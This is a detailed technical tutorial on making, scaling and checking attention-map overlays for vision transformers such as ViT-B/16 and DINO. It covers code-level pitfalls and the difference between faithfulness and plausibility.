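# Attention overlays for vision transformers: making them, reading them and checking them

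## Patches, tokens and attention weights in an image transformer

An attention overlay is a map of numbers from inside a vision transformer, drawn on top of the photograph the network was given. A vision transformer is a neural network that handles an image as a sequence of small squares, called patches. The map is shown as colour or as a transparency mask, so that some patches stay bright and the rest fade towards black. If the photograph shows a dog on a lawn, the dog may stay visible while the lawn goes dark, and people tend to describe such a result as "where the model looked". *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) mentions debugging and checking that a model is fair as reasons for wanting such a picture. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of heatmaps that mark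 the regions supporting a class, points to users who have a correct label and need to know whether the model reached it through a shortcut in the background. *ViT-Explainer* (Hernandez, Fernández-Espinosa and colleagues, 2026), a web tool for learning how these networks work, includes an interactive overlay, and five of the six people in its user study said it helped them understand attention at the level of patches. The network produces millions of numbers for each image, and what people can learn from an overlay depends on which of them it displays.

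### From an image to 197 tokens

ViT-B/16 is a convenient example. It is the "Base" size of the Vision Transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, and the 16 is the width of a patch in pixels. The network cuts a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 non-overlapping patches, 14 across and 14 down. In general, an image of height H and width W contains N = HW/P² patches that are P pixels wide, so halving the patch width quadruples the number of patches.

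Each patch holds 16 × 16 pixels in three colour channels, or 768 numbers. The network flattens these into a list and multiplies it by a learned matrix to produce the patch's token, a vector that also happens to have 768 entries in ViT-B/16 (the "Large" model uses 1,024). The network then adds a class token, or CLS, at the front of the sequence, which brings the total to 197 tokens. The class token starts out the same for every image, and its final state represents the whole image.

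Attention by itself ignores order, so the network also adds a learned position vector to each token. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues left these vectors out, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell from 64.2% to 61.4% in a test that fits a simple classifier to five examples per class. Position vectors built for a two-dimensional grid did no better (64.0%) than vectors for a plain list (64.2%). The network receives the patches as a list, so whoever makes an overlay has to arrange them back into a grid. The list runs row by row from the top left, as Purdue University's *Notebook 4*, a set of teaching notes, shows on a toy image. If the class token is token 0, and rows and columns are also counted from 0, the patch in row r and column c is token 1 + 14r + c. The bottom right patch is token 196.

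### What one layer does

The 197 tokens pass through 12 layers of the same design. Each layer has an attention step followed by a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Tokens exchange information only in the attention step.

The mechanism comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who designed it for translating text. Three learned matrices turn each token into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the network takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token j, including its own, and divides by the square root of d, the length of the query:

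s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

It then turns the 197 scores for token i into shares with the softmax function:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i0) + exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_i196))

Stacking all the queries as the rows of a matrix Q and all the keys as the rows of K gives the usual compact form:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

with the softmax running over each row separately. The result is a 197 by 197 table of attention weights. Every weight lies between 0 and 1, and every row sums to 1. Token i then receives the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight in row i.

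Each attention weight is a share of a total of 1, so it depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. If a token gathers from only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the first score to 3 changes the weights to 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The second and third tokens lose more than half their weight although their scores haven't changed. A patch may therefore look dim in an overlay only because some other token has a very high score. For scale, a token that spread its weight evenly over all 197 tokens would give each about 0.005.

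Dividing by √d makes training easier. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, as in ViT-B/16, scores would typically be about 8 in size, and softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token, leaving almost no gradient. Dividing by 8 brings the typical size back to about 1.

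Each such computation is called a head. ViT-B/16 runs 12 heads side by side in each layer, each with its own query, key and value matrices and therefore its own table A. The 64 comes from dividing 768 entries among the 12 heads. The layer joins the 12 outputs end to end, which restores the length of 768, and passes them through one more learned matrix. Twelve heads in 12 layers make 144 attention tables for one image, each with 38,809 entries, or about 5.6 million weights. An overlay can show only 196 numbers, so making one means selecting some of these weights or averaging them.

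Two further pieces of the layer matter for reading the result, because neither leaves any trace in A. The first is the residual connection: the network adds the output of each step to what was already there. Leaving out some details of the normalisation, a layer does this to its tokens z:

z′ = attention(norm(z)) + z

z_new = MLP(norm(z′)) + z′

Here "norm" rescales each token's vector before the step. Attention adds its output to the old vector, and the attention weights do not show how large that addition is relative to the old vector. The MLP expands each token's vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and reduces it back to 768. It processes each token separately, so it moves no information between patches, but it can change each token a great deal.

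After the first layer, token 40 no longer holds only the contents of patch 40, because it can include information from any of the other 196 tokens. By layer 12, "token 40" refers more to a position in the sequence than to a piece of the image, but an overlay made from layer 12 still draws that token's weight onto the pixels of patch 40.

After the last layer, the network discards the 196 patch tokens and passes only the class token to the classification head. In Dosovitskiy and colleagues' fine-tuned models, this head is a single linear layer that turns the class token's 768 numbers into one score per class, or 1,000 scores for the usual ImageNet labels. The image can therefore influence the scores only through what the class token gathered over the 12 layers. In layer 12, the patch tokens' rows of the attention matrix have no effect on the scores, because they update only tokens that the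 network discards.

### The four blocks of the attention matrix

In what follows, the entry in row i and column j of the attention table is the share of its attention that token i gives to token j, so each row shows how much one token gathers from each token. Chefer and colleagues use the same convention, as does most code for vision transformers. With the class token at index 0, the table has four blocks of very unequal size.

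| Block | Place in the matrix | Weights | What they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS to CLS | row 0, column 0 | 1 | the share the class token gives itself |
| CLS to patch | row 0, columns 1 to 196 | 196 | the share the class token gives each patch |
| patch to CLS | rows 1 to 196, column 0 | 196 | the share each patch gives the class token |
| patch to patch | rows 1 to 196, columns 1 to 196 | 38,416 | the share each patch gives each patch |

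CLS-to-patch and patch-to-CLS attention are easy to confuse, but their weights can differ. CLS-to-patch attention compares the class token's query with the patches' keys, while patch-to-CLS attention compares the patches' queries with the class token's key. The 196 CLS-to-patch weights sum to 1 minus the class token's weight on itself, so a larger weight on one patch leaves less for the rest. The patch-to-CLS weights come from 196 separate rows of the attention matrix, so they could all be high or all be close to zero.

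Some sources transpose the attention matrix. Phuong and Hutter (2022) warn that the matrices in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, their pseudocode description of the architecture, are transposed relative to most of the literature. They compute the scores as KᵀQ and apply softmax down each column, so in their notation the columns gather. Reading the first row of such a matrix as CLS-to-patch attention gives patch-to-CLS attention instead. This causes no error message, because both are lists of 196 numbers between 0 and 1 that fit the 14 by 14 grid. The weights sum to 1 along each row if rows gather and down each column if columns gather, so adding up the entries along each axis shows which convention a matrix uses.

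Token layout varies between models. Some add registers, which are extra tokens without image content, so a script that reads patches from index 1 to the end will pick up the wrong entries. Others have no class token, and so no CLS row to draw. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging the patch tokens before the classifier worked about as well as using a class token, once they had changed the learning rate. Many newer designs don't compute attention over the whole image in a single matrix. Of the seven transformer models that Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, only ViT-B/16 had a class-token attention matrix covering the full image. The other six included Swin, which computes attention inside local windows, and EfficientViT, which replaces softmax attention with a linear form that needs less computation.

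### Gathering and causing

People usually make an overlay to find out why the model gave its answer, which makes the overlay a candidate attribution method. An attribution method, as Nishankar and colleagues use the term, maps a model's decision back onto the input by giving each pixel or patch a relevance score. These scores can come from gradients, from deliberately occluding parts of the image, or from attention weights.

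An attribution map is faithful if its scores match what drives the model's output. Researchers usually contrast faithfulness with plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models whose terms also apply to images, defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. As a worst case, it describes a judge who trusts a prediction that a defendant will reoffend after reading a plausible but unfaithful explanation. For images, a map that neatly outlines a dog looks right because a person would use the dog to recognise it, but that isn't evidence that the model did. If the model relied on the lawn, a faithful map would highlight the grass and look like a mistake. Eshghi and colleagues therefore distinguish faithfulness from localisation, which is how closely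 a map matches boxes or outlines drawn by people. Since nobody can directly observe the model's true reasons, researchers usually estimate faithfulness by covering parts of the image and measuring how far the output falls.

A map is class-specific if it changes with the class one asks about. Chefer and colleagues complain that many methods in practice return the same map for every class, even when the image contains several objects. Raw attention weights cannot be class-specific, because the network computes all 144 tables before the classification head produces any score. The same class token then feeds all 1,000 scores, so the weights are the same for "cat", "dog" and every other class. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) illustrates the problem with a photograph of two dogs. Rollout, which multiplies attention matrices across layers, highlights both dogs even when the prediction concerns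 only one, whereas a method from Chefer and colleagues that works backwards from the chosen class isolates the right dog.

The phrase "where the model looked" often mixes up two questions. The first is which tokens a given head takes information from when it updates a given token, and the attention matrix answers that exactly. The second is which part of the image caused the output, which depends on what would have happened if that part had been different. Attention weights don't contain that information. Chefer and colleagues call it "myopic" to reduce a head to the match between queries and keys, because this leaves out the values, which are what the head actually moves between tokens, and every other kind of layer. A patch can receive a large weight and still contribute little because its value vector is short. The two questions may have the same answer for a particular model and image,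 but it takes a test to establish that.

### The early pictures

Attention pictures date back to the original transformer paper. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might, as a side benefit, make models easier to interpret, and they printed examples from their translation model in an appendix. In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues averaged attention across the heads of a ViT-L/16 and combined the layers by rollout to map the output token back to the image. They concluded that the model attends to regions that are "semantically relevant for classification". To guard against cherry-picking, they showed a random selection of maps as well as chosen examples, but they judged the maps by eye, which can assess whether they are plausible but not whether they are faithful.

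A year later, *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, a way of training vision transformers without labels, and published the images that many people now picture when they hear "attention map". The images show CLS-to-patch attention from the last layer only, with each head in its own colour. Different heads highlighted different objects or parts of objects, closely enough to serve as rough segmentations. The maps look sharp partly because the patches were 8 pixels wide and the images 480, which gave each map 60 by 60 cells, or 3,600, compared with 196 for a ViT-B/16 at its usual size.

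## From a row of weights to a mask over the image

Maps like the ones that Caron and colleagues published take seven steps: get the attention weights, select a row, drop the entries that are not patches, arrange the rest as a grid, enlarge the grid to the size of the image, rescale the values, and blend the result with the photograph. The network supplies only the weights. Everything after that is up to whoever draws the overlay, and the last steps can make the same 196 numbers look like a spotlight or like an almost untouched photograph. In pseudocode, for a model with patches P pixels wide and R registers:

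```
x      = preprocess(photo)             # exactly what the model receives
A      = attention_weights(model, x)   # A[layer][head, i, j], after softmax
row    = A[layer][head, i]             # i = 0 is the class token
w      = row[1 + R :]                  # patches only
n_down = height(x) / P
n_wide = width(x) / P
grid   = reshape(w, n_down, n_wide)    # fills row by row
big    = enlarge(grid, height(x), width(x))
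m      = rescale(big)                  # values from 0 to 1
output = m * image + (1 - m) * background
```

### Getting the weights

Most current code computes attention without storing the weights. Many vision transformers run on PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks, and call its function *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention*, which takes the queries, keys and values and returns only the attention output. Where it can, this function uses fused kernels, optimised routines that merge the softmax and the multiplication by the values into one operation. PyTorch's developers say that returning the weights would defeat those optimisations.

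The weights can take up a lot of memory. A ViT-S/8 has 6 heads in each of 12 layers and handles 3,601 tokens for the 480-pixel images that Caron and colleagues used. That makes about 934 million weights for one image, or 3.7 gigabytes at 32 bits each. Keeping only the class token's row from each table takes about one megabyte.

The easiest way to get the weights is to switch off the fused code. In timm, a large collection of pretrained image models, every attention block has a setting called `fused_attn`. Devoto, in *Visualizing attention maps in pre-trained Vision Transformers from Timm*, sets it to False in each block of a small model. Each block then produces the weights as an intermediate result, so a standard feature extraction tool can return them for all 12 layers in one pass. Timm also has a global switch, `set_fused_attn(False)`, which has to be called before the model is created.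 Older scripts that look up the softmax output by name can break after a timm upgrade because the fused code has no such output.

In Transformers, Hugging Face's model library, the plain version is named "eager". According to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, all the versions perform the same computation. A user can choose one when loading the model, with `attn_implementation="eager"`, or change it afterwards with `set_attn_implementation("eager")`. In a model that handles both images and text, the setting can apply to the image part alone, so the language part keeps its fast code. Setting `output_attentions=True` may not be enough, because with fused attention active the result can be a list of twelve entries that are all `None`. Weights can also be missing because of a bug. Version 5 of the library returned none for the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions,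 and the fix is documented in transformers' *Fix CLIPOutput attentions not being returned*.

PyTorch's `MultiheadAttention`, a ready-made attention layer, returns weights by default, but it averages them over the heads unless the caller sets `average_attn_weights=False`. The vision transformers in torchvision, PyTorch's image library, use this layer with `need_weights=False`, so a script has to override that argument to get the weights.

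If a model has no such switch, a script can capture the queries and keys and compute softmax(QKᵀ/√d). PyTorch's documentation gives a plain Python equivalent of the fast function, which only needs to be changed to return the weights along with the output. The script has to repeat everything the model does to the queries and keys before multiplying them, such as the normalisation some models apply. DINOv3, the 2025 successor to DINO, uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the patch's position. A script that leaves out this rotation still produces rows that sum to 1, and the map may look reasonable, but the weights are not the ones the model used.

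Dropout, which sets random weights to zero during training, can also cause mistakes. According to PyTorch's documentation, the fast function applies it whenever the dropout value is above zero, even outside training. Comparing the model's class scores before and after the code change catches most of these mistakes, provided the model runs on the recomputed weights. The scores should match except for tiny differences caused by the kernels rounding differently.

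*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) is a toolkit that lets users access the internal activations of more than 75 image and video transformers through one interface, without patching the models by hand. It also includes tools for displaying attention.

### From 197 weights to a grid

For ViT-B/16, extraction usually gives one array per layer with the shape (1, 12, 197, 197). The dimensions are images, heads, gathering tokens, and the tokens they gather from. Fixing the layer, the head and the gathering token leaves a row of 197 weights. Many people average the heads before selecting a row. The usual choice is the class token's row, at index 0, but a patch's own row or a column of the table suits other questions.

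How many entries to drop depends on the model. In ViT-B/16 it is one, the class token's weight on itself. The distilled version of DeiT has a second special token, so its patches start at index 2. In Hugging Face's *DINOv3*, four registers follow the class token, and the example code starts the patches at `1 + num_register_tokens`, which is index 5. A script should read `num_register_tokens` from the loaded model, because the default in the configuration class is 0 while the released small model has 4. The register version of DINOv2 also has four by default. Hugging Face describes its usage as identical to that of the version without registers, which may be true of the commands, but the patches start at a different index. The patches come last in all of these models, so a script can instead take the last N entries, where N is the number of patches.

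The grid has as many rows as the height of the model's input divided by P, and as many columns as its width divided by P. Their product should equal the number of weights left, which is worth checking. In Hugging Face's DINOv3 example, a 224 by 224 pixel input with 16-pixel patches makes 196 patches, but a comment in the code gives the number as 256, which would be right for 14-pixel patches. The code still works because it calculates the number. NumPy and PyTorch fill a grid row by row, which matches the order of the patches. MATLAB, R and Julia fill it column by column, so a script in those languages has to swap the two dimensions when reshaping and then transpose the result.

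A tiny image makes the remaining steps easy to follow by hand. If it has four patches in a 2 by 2 grid, the sequence has five tokens. Suppose the class token's row, with the class token first, is

[0.20, 0.08, 0.44, 0.20, 0.08]

Dropping the first entry and filling the grid row by row gives

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| top | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| bottom | 0.20 | 0.08 |

These four weights sum to 0.80 because the class token's weight on itself is 0.20. Dividing them by 0.80 would make them sum to 1, but it wouldn't change the final picture under most of the scalings below. The overlay doesn't show the class token's weight on itself, so readers can tell only from the caption whether that weight makes up most of the token's attention.

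### Enlarging the grid

Each cell of a 14 by 14 grid covers 16 by 16 pixels. Nearest-neighbour enlargement repeats the cell's value over all of its pixels, which produces visible blocks. Bilinear enlargement gives each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest cell centres, and cubic enlargement uses the nearest sixteen.

Devoto plots the 14 by 14 blocks as they are. *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (Gosthipaty and Paul, 2022), a Keras tutorial, enlarges the mask with bilinear interpolation, while Eqxvision's *ViT* tutorial uses cubic interpolation.

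Blocks show the true resolution of the map, and a reader can match each one to a single weight. Smooth maps are easier to look at because they have no block edges to distract from the contours of the photograph, but they put weight where there was none. Bilinear enlargement spreads a lone bright patch 8 pixels into each of its neighbours, even if their own weights are close to zero. Cubic enlargement can also overshoot, so that values next to a bright patch drop below the lowest weight in the grid and need clipping before they serve as opacity. Blocks are the better default for checking a model, where this accuracy matters more than looks. A smooth version is fine for a figure if the caption gives the patch size.

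Only more tokens can make the map itself finer, as in Caron and colleagues' 60 by 60 maps, but more tokens take more memory and computation. Doubling the height and width of an image makes each attention table about 16 times as large. The position vectors also have to be stretched to fit the new grid, which Caron and colleagues did with cubic interpolation.

### Rescaling the weights

Raw weights are too small to use as opacity. If attention were spread evenly over 197 tokens, for example, the mask would be almost black. Rescaling stretches the weights into a visible range and affects the look of an overlay more than any other step.

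Dividing by the maximum is the simplest method. The brightest patch becomes 1 and the others keep their proportions, so a patch with half the top weight gets half the opacity. Gosthipaty and Paul do this for their rollout mask. Min-max scaling also subtracts the minimum:

m = (w − min) / (max − min)

In the 2 by 2 example the minimum is 0.08 and the range is 0.36, so the four patches become 0, 1, 0.33 and 0. Now take another class-token row, in which the weights are almost uniform:

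[0.20, 0.199, 0.202, 0.200, 0.199]

The minimum is 0.199 and the range is 0.003, so after min-max scaling the patches' values again become 0, 1, 0.33 and 0, and the two overlays are identical. The top patch receives 5.5 times as much attention as the weakest one in the first row, but only 1.5% more in the second.

Many scripts apply min-max scaling implicitly. The `imshow` function in matplotlib, Python's standard plotting library, maps the smallest value to the bottom of the colour scale and the largest to the top unless the caller sets limits. Devoto, Gosthipaty and Paul, and Eqxvision all plot each head separately with `imshow` and set no limits, so the same yellow in two neighbouring panels can stand for very different weights.

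Another option is to divide each weight by the uniform weight, which is 1/197 for ViT-B/16 and 1/5 in the tiny example. A value of 1 then means that the patch gets the same weight as it would if attention were spread evenly. This makes maps comparable across images and across models with different numbers of tokens. A weight of 0.01 is about twice the uniform weight among 197 tokens and 36 times the uniform weight among 3,601. The values have no natural upper limit, so whoever draws the map has to choose a ceiling, such as 3 or 10, and keep it fixed. With a ceiling of 3, the opacities in the first row become 0.13, 0.73, 0.33 and 0.13, while in the second row all four round to 0.33 or 0.34. The second overlay is an evenly dimmed photograph, as it should be when the weights are nearly uniform.

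The last method turns the map into a yes-or-no mask. Caron and colleagues kept the patches with the largest weights until they held 60% of the total weight on the patches. In the first row, 60% of 0.80 is 0.48. The top patch has only 0.44, so the mask also needs the next one, with 0.20, and keeps two patches, the top right and the bottom left. In the almost uniform row, the two largest weights add up to only 0.402, so the mask needs a third patch. The remaining two are tied at 0.199, so the choice between them depends on the sorting routine. The mask should be made before the map is enlarged, because it keeps or drops whole patches.

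| Scaling | Concentrated row | Almost uniform row |
|---|---|---|
| divide by maximum | 0.18, 1, 0.45, 0.18 | 0.99, 1, 0.99, 0.99 |
| min-max | 0, 1, 0.33, 0 | 0, 1, 0.33, 0 |
| multiple of uniform weight | 0.4, 2.2, 1, 0.4 | 0.995, 1.01, 1, 0.995 |
| top 60% of the mass | keeps 2 patches | keeps 3 patches |

A yes-or-no mask is useful when there is something to compare it with. Caron and colleagues measured how well their masks matched the true outlines of objects in PASCAL VOC12, a standard set of labelled photographs. They used the Jaccard similarity, which is the area two shapes share divided by the area they cover together. For a ViT-S/16, the score was 45.9 after DINO training and 27.3 after ordinary training with labels. A random baseline scored 22.0, so a 60% mask can overlap an object a fair amount by chance. The threshold always keeps some patches, but the number it keeps is informative.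 A uniform map needs 118 of 196 patches to reach 60%, so a mask of 10 patches means the attention was concentrated.

Dividing by the maximum is a good default for a single picture because it doesn't create contrast that the weights lack. But with this method, as with min-max scaling, one patch with an extreme weight darkens all the others. Expressing weights as multiples of the uniform weight, with a fixed ceiling, works better for comparing images, layers or models. Min-max scaling shows faint structure most clearly, and it is defensible if the caption gives the minimum and maximum.

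### Blending the map with the photograph

A transparency mask uses the rescaled map m as opacity, separately for each pixel and colour channel:

output = m × image + (1 − m) × background

Where m is 1 the photograph stays as it was, and where m is 0 only the background remains. With a black background the second term vanishes and the formula becomes m × image, which is how Gosthipaty and Paul draw their rollout. A heat map turns m into a colour and mixes it with the photograph at a constant opacity a:

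output = a × colour(m) + (1 − a) × image

Gosthipaty and Paul use an a of 0.6 for their heat maps and Eqxvision uses 0.4.

The transparency mask is easy to understand without a legend, and it adds no colours. But the reader can't separate the brightness of the map from the brightness of the photograph. Suppose a black dog with pixel values around 40 (on a scale from 0 to 255) stands in front of a white wall with values around 240. If m is 1 for the dog and 0.33 for the wall, the dog stays at 40 and the wall drops to about 80, so the wall is still twice as bright although the dog has three times the opacity. A white or mid-grey background makes faded areas easier to recognise in dark photographs. The mask also hides areas with low weights, which a reader may need to see to judge whether the model ignored something important.

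A heat map keeps the whole photograph visible and, with a colour bar, lets the reader estimate the weights. But the tint mixes with the colours of the scene, so red bricks under a low weight can be hard to tell from grey ones under a high weight.

The colour scale also affects how an overlay is read. Eqxvision uses jet, a rainbow that runs from blue through green and yellow to red. Its lightness rises and then falls, so the middle of the range looks brightest, and the quick change around yellow can look like an edge in the data. Inferno, which Gosthipaty and Paul use, and viridis, which Devoto uses, get steadily lighter, so they still make sense in a greyscale printout.

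The picture under the map should be the model's input after cropping and resizing, with its colours restored, because preprocessing shifts and scales the pixel values. The original ViT models take values between −1 and 1, while DeiT and DINO take values with the ImageNet mean subtracted and the result divided by the standard deviation. Using the wrong preprocessing causes no error message, but it changes the attention weights.

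### Mistakes that still produce a picture

A script that mixes up token positions usually runs without complaint and draws something that looks like an attention map.

The most common mistake is an offset of one token, which happens when the script takes the first 196 entries of the row instead of dropping the class token. The top left cell then shows the class token's weight on itself. Patches move one cell to the right, except that the last patch in each grid row moves to the start of the next row and the bottom right patch is lost. On a 14 by 14 grid, the highlight sits 16 pixels to the right of the object. In the 2 by 2 example, the bright patch moves from the top right to the bottom left.

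Forgetting to skip the registers causes a larger shift. A model with four registers has 201 tokens at the usual size. Taking everything from index 1 leaves 200 weights, which don't fit a 14 by 14 grid, so the program stops with an error. If the script takes exactly 196 entries from index 1, it runs without an error, but the whole map moves four cells to the right and the first four cells of the top row show registers.

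A transposed grid mirrors the map across the diagonal from the top left to the bottom right. The map still looks right for an object near that diagonal, and since most photographs have their subject in the middle, this mistake can go unnoticed for a long time. In the 2 by 2 example, transposing the grid moves the bright patch from the top right to the bottom left, as an offset does, so you can't tell the two mistakes apart from that symptom alone.

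Gosthipaty and Paul's heat map code puts the width before the height when it forms the grid. This does no harm there because the grid is square. For an image 320 pixels high and 480 wide, the correct grid has 20 rows of 30 columns. Filling 30 rows of 20 columns instead breaks up the pattern, so that a vertical bar, for example, becomes two dashed bars ten columns apart.

Drawing the map over the uncropped photograph is a harder mistake to spot. For their rollout picture, Gosthipaty and Paul resize the photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and give the model the central 224 by 224, but then stretch the map over the whole original. The map lines up at the centre but is shifted outwards towards the edges, by up to 16 pixels on the resized image, which is the width of a patch. It also covers a border, 23% of the picture, that the model never received. Drawing the map on the crop, as the same tutorial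 does for its heat maps, fixes this. So does placing the map where the crop was in the photograph and marking the border as unseen.

If preprocessing squashes a photograph into a square without cropping it, stretching the map back over the whole original is correct. Hugging Face's DINOv3 example turns a 640 by 480 pixel photograph into a 224 by 224 input, and you can't tell from the output size alone whether the photograph was squashed or cropped. If it was squashed, each cell covers about 46 by 34 pixels of the original.

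Edges finer than a patch always come from the way the map is drawn. Smooth enlargement can curve the boundary of a bright area around an ear or a paw smaller than one patch. Redrawing the map in blocks shows how much of that curve came from the weights. A transparency mask also makes the map look more precise than it is, because the dog's sharp outline comes from the photograph under the mask. A map that covers the dog and a little of the lawn can therefore look like a careful cut-out of the dog.

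Two quick tests find most position errors. The first replaces the real row with an artificial one that puts all the weight on a single patch. In a ViT-B/16 grid, the patch at row 2, column 9 (counting from 0) is token 38, and the overlay should light up exactly that square. A position off the diagonal works best because it also reveals a transposed grid. This test checks the drawing code but assumes where the patches start in the sequence. The second test checks that assumption by changing the pixels of one patch in the input and comparing the tokens just before the first layer with those from the original image. Tokens have not yet exchanged information at that point, so only one should change, and its index is that patch's position in the sequence.

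## Which attention to show: from the class token, to the class token, or between patches

CLS-to-patch, patch-to-CLS and patch-to-patch attention can give completely different maps for the same head and the same photograph.

Suppose the 2 by 2 image from the drawing examples shows a dog on a lawn, with the dog's face at the top right, its body at the bottom right and only grass on the left. One head's full attention table might look like this, with the gathering token at the start of each row:

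| | CLS | top left (grass) | top right (face) | bottom left (grass) | bottom right (body) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| top left (grass) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| top right (face) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| bottom left (grass) | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| bottom right (body) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The CLS-to-patch map is the first row without its first entry, and its brightest patch is the dog's face. The patch-to-CLS map is the first column without its first entry. Its values are 0.50, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.10, so the grass is bright and the dog is dark. The patch-to-patch map for the face has values 0.05, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.35, so the whole dog is bright. The caption "attention map" could describe any of the three.

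Authors also use the names inconsistently. *TraceCLIP* (2026), a method for getting local descriptions out of CLIP, uses "patch-to-CLS contributions" to mean what each patch adds to the class token. It computes them from the class token's row, so here they belong with CLS-to-patch attention. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) takes the class token's weights from the first row of the matrix in its formula, but its diagram caption refers to the last column. A caption such as "weights the class token gives to the patches, last layer, head 3" avoids the problem.

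### Weights from the class token

If a classifier's only input is the class token, it can use only the image information that token has gathered, so the class token's row is the natural one to show. The weights in that row sum to 1, so the map ranks patches within one image, head and layer.

The model may still use a patch that looks dim. In the small table the dog's body gets 0.08, the same as the top left grass. But the face's attention to the body is 0.35, so the face's token takes in information about the body, and the class token can get that information from the face's token in the next layer.

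The map leaves out the class token's weight on itself and any attention that went to registers. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) warns that if the class token attends mainly to registers, the map over the patches may look cleaner and still be uninformative. Suppose the registers and the class token hold 0.90 of the weight and the patches share the other 0.10. Once the map is divided by its maximum, the overlay can be identical to one in which the patches hold 0.80. Giving the total weight on the patches in the caption distinguishes the two cases.

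How useful the bright patches are depends on the model, and the evidence for DINO is fairly good. Dallain and colleagues took the last layer's CLS-to-patch maps, kept the maximum over heads at each position, and revealed a square of 3 by 3 patches around the highest value. They then blocked out that area of the map and repeated the step up to ten times, classifying the image from the revealed patches alone. Accuracy rose faster than with random squares, even though the chosen squares overlapped more and so revealed fewer patches. In another test, they gave a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, a single crop covering 2.1% of the image. Crops chosen from DINO's map gave higher accuracy than random crops, central crops or crops chosen with two visual saliency models.

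People also use these maps to compare two versions of a model. *Representation by Design in Generation* (2026) trains an image generator with an extra objective for its class token, and shows on selected examples that attention then concentrates more on muzzles, matchsticks and the grid of a crossword. The paper adds that the maps describe what the model learned but don't establish what caused its gains.

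### How well DINO's maps outline objects

The best-known numbers for CLS-to-patch maps are the Jaccard similarities that Caron and colleagues measured with their 60% masks on PASCAL VOC12. Their full list for a ViT-S/16, in percentages, includes other ways of training without labels:

| Training | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| none (random weights) | 22.0 |
| with labels | 27.3 |
| DINO without multi-crop | 45.1 |
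| DINO | 45.9 |
| MoCo-v2 | 46.3 |
| SwAV | 46.8 |
| BYOL | 47.8 |

Multi-crop is a training step that compares large and small crops of the same image. MoCo-v2, SwAV and BYOL, which also learn from unlabelled images, score about as well as DINO, so the effect doesn't depend on DINO's particular training method. Training with labels adds only 5.3 points to the score of an untrained network.

With patches 8 pixels wide, the scores are 44.7 for DINO, 23.7 for training with labels and 21.8 for random weights. The finer maps look much sharper in print, but they don't overlap the objects any better.

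The scores come from the best head of each model. A new photograph has no object outlines to choose a head by, so its overlay will probably match the object less well. Even for the best DINO masks, the overlap with the object is less than half of the area the two cover together. The paper's main text gives the threshold as 60% of the weight, but its appendix gives 80% for the same three scores, so anyone reproducing the result should try both.

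Architecture matters as well as training. Yu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, tested CRATE, a transformer in which each head uses a single matrix for queries, keys and values, and so matches tokens by how similar they are. Trained with labels, a small CRATE with 8-pixel patches had a mean intersection over union (mIoU) of 23.9 on PASCAL VOC12, compared with 14.1 for an ordinary ViT-S/8 trained with labels and 27.0 for one trained with DINO. These scores come from a different protocol, so they can't be compared with the Jaccard numbers above.

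### Weights to the class token

A patch-to-CLS map shows which patches take in the class token's summary of the image. Its values come from separate rows of the attention matrix, so they needn't sum to 1. They sum to 1.30 in the small table and could sum to anything from 0 to 196 in a ViT-B/16. Keeping "the top 60% of the weight", as for DINO's masks, makes little sense here because the values aren't shares of one token's attention. A fixed scale, such as multiples of the uniform weight, works better. The column's average is also worth reporting, and in the example it is 0.325, compared with 0.20 if every patch spread its attention evenly.

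A low value doesn't show that a patch has a low score with the class token, because the softmax also depends on the patch's scores with the other tokens. For example, if a patch has a score of 1 with the class token and 0 with each of the other four tokens, its attention to the class token is 0.40. If its score with one of those four were 3 instead, its attention to the class token would be 0.11.

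In the example, the map shows only that the grass patches gathered information from the class token. The usual misreading is that bright patches supplied information to the class token, which would mean the model recognised the dog by the grass.

The choice of layer can also make the map meaningless. In the first layer, the class token doesn't yet hold any information about the photograph. In the last layer, the patches' rows no longer affect the prediction if the classifier discards its patch tokens. That leaves layers 2 to 11 for a ViT-B/16 of this kind.

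There is little published evidence on patch-to-CLS maps, and most of it is indirect. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) measures how similar the class token and the patch tokens are at successive points inside each layer. Attention makes them much more similar, while the normalisation just before attention pushes their similarity close to zero. Patches seem to end up sharing content with the class token, but the measurement doesn't show which patches got it from the class token, since the class token also gathers content from them.

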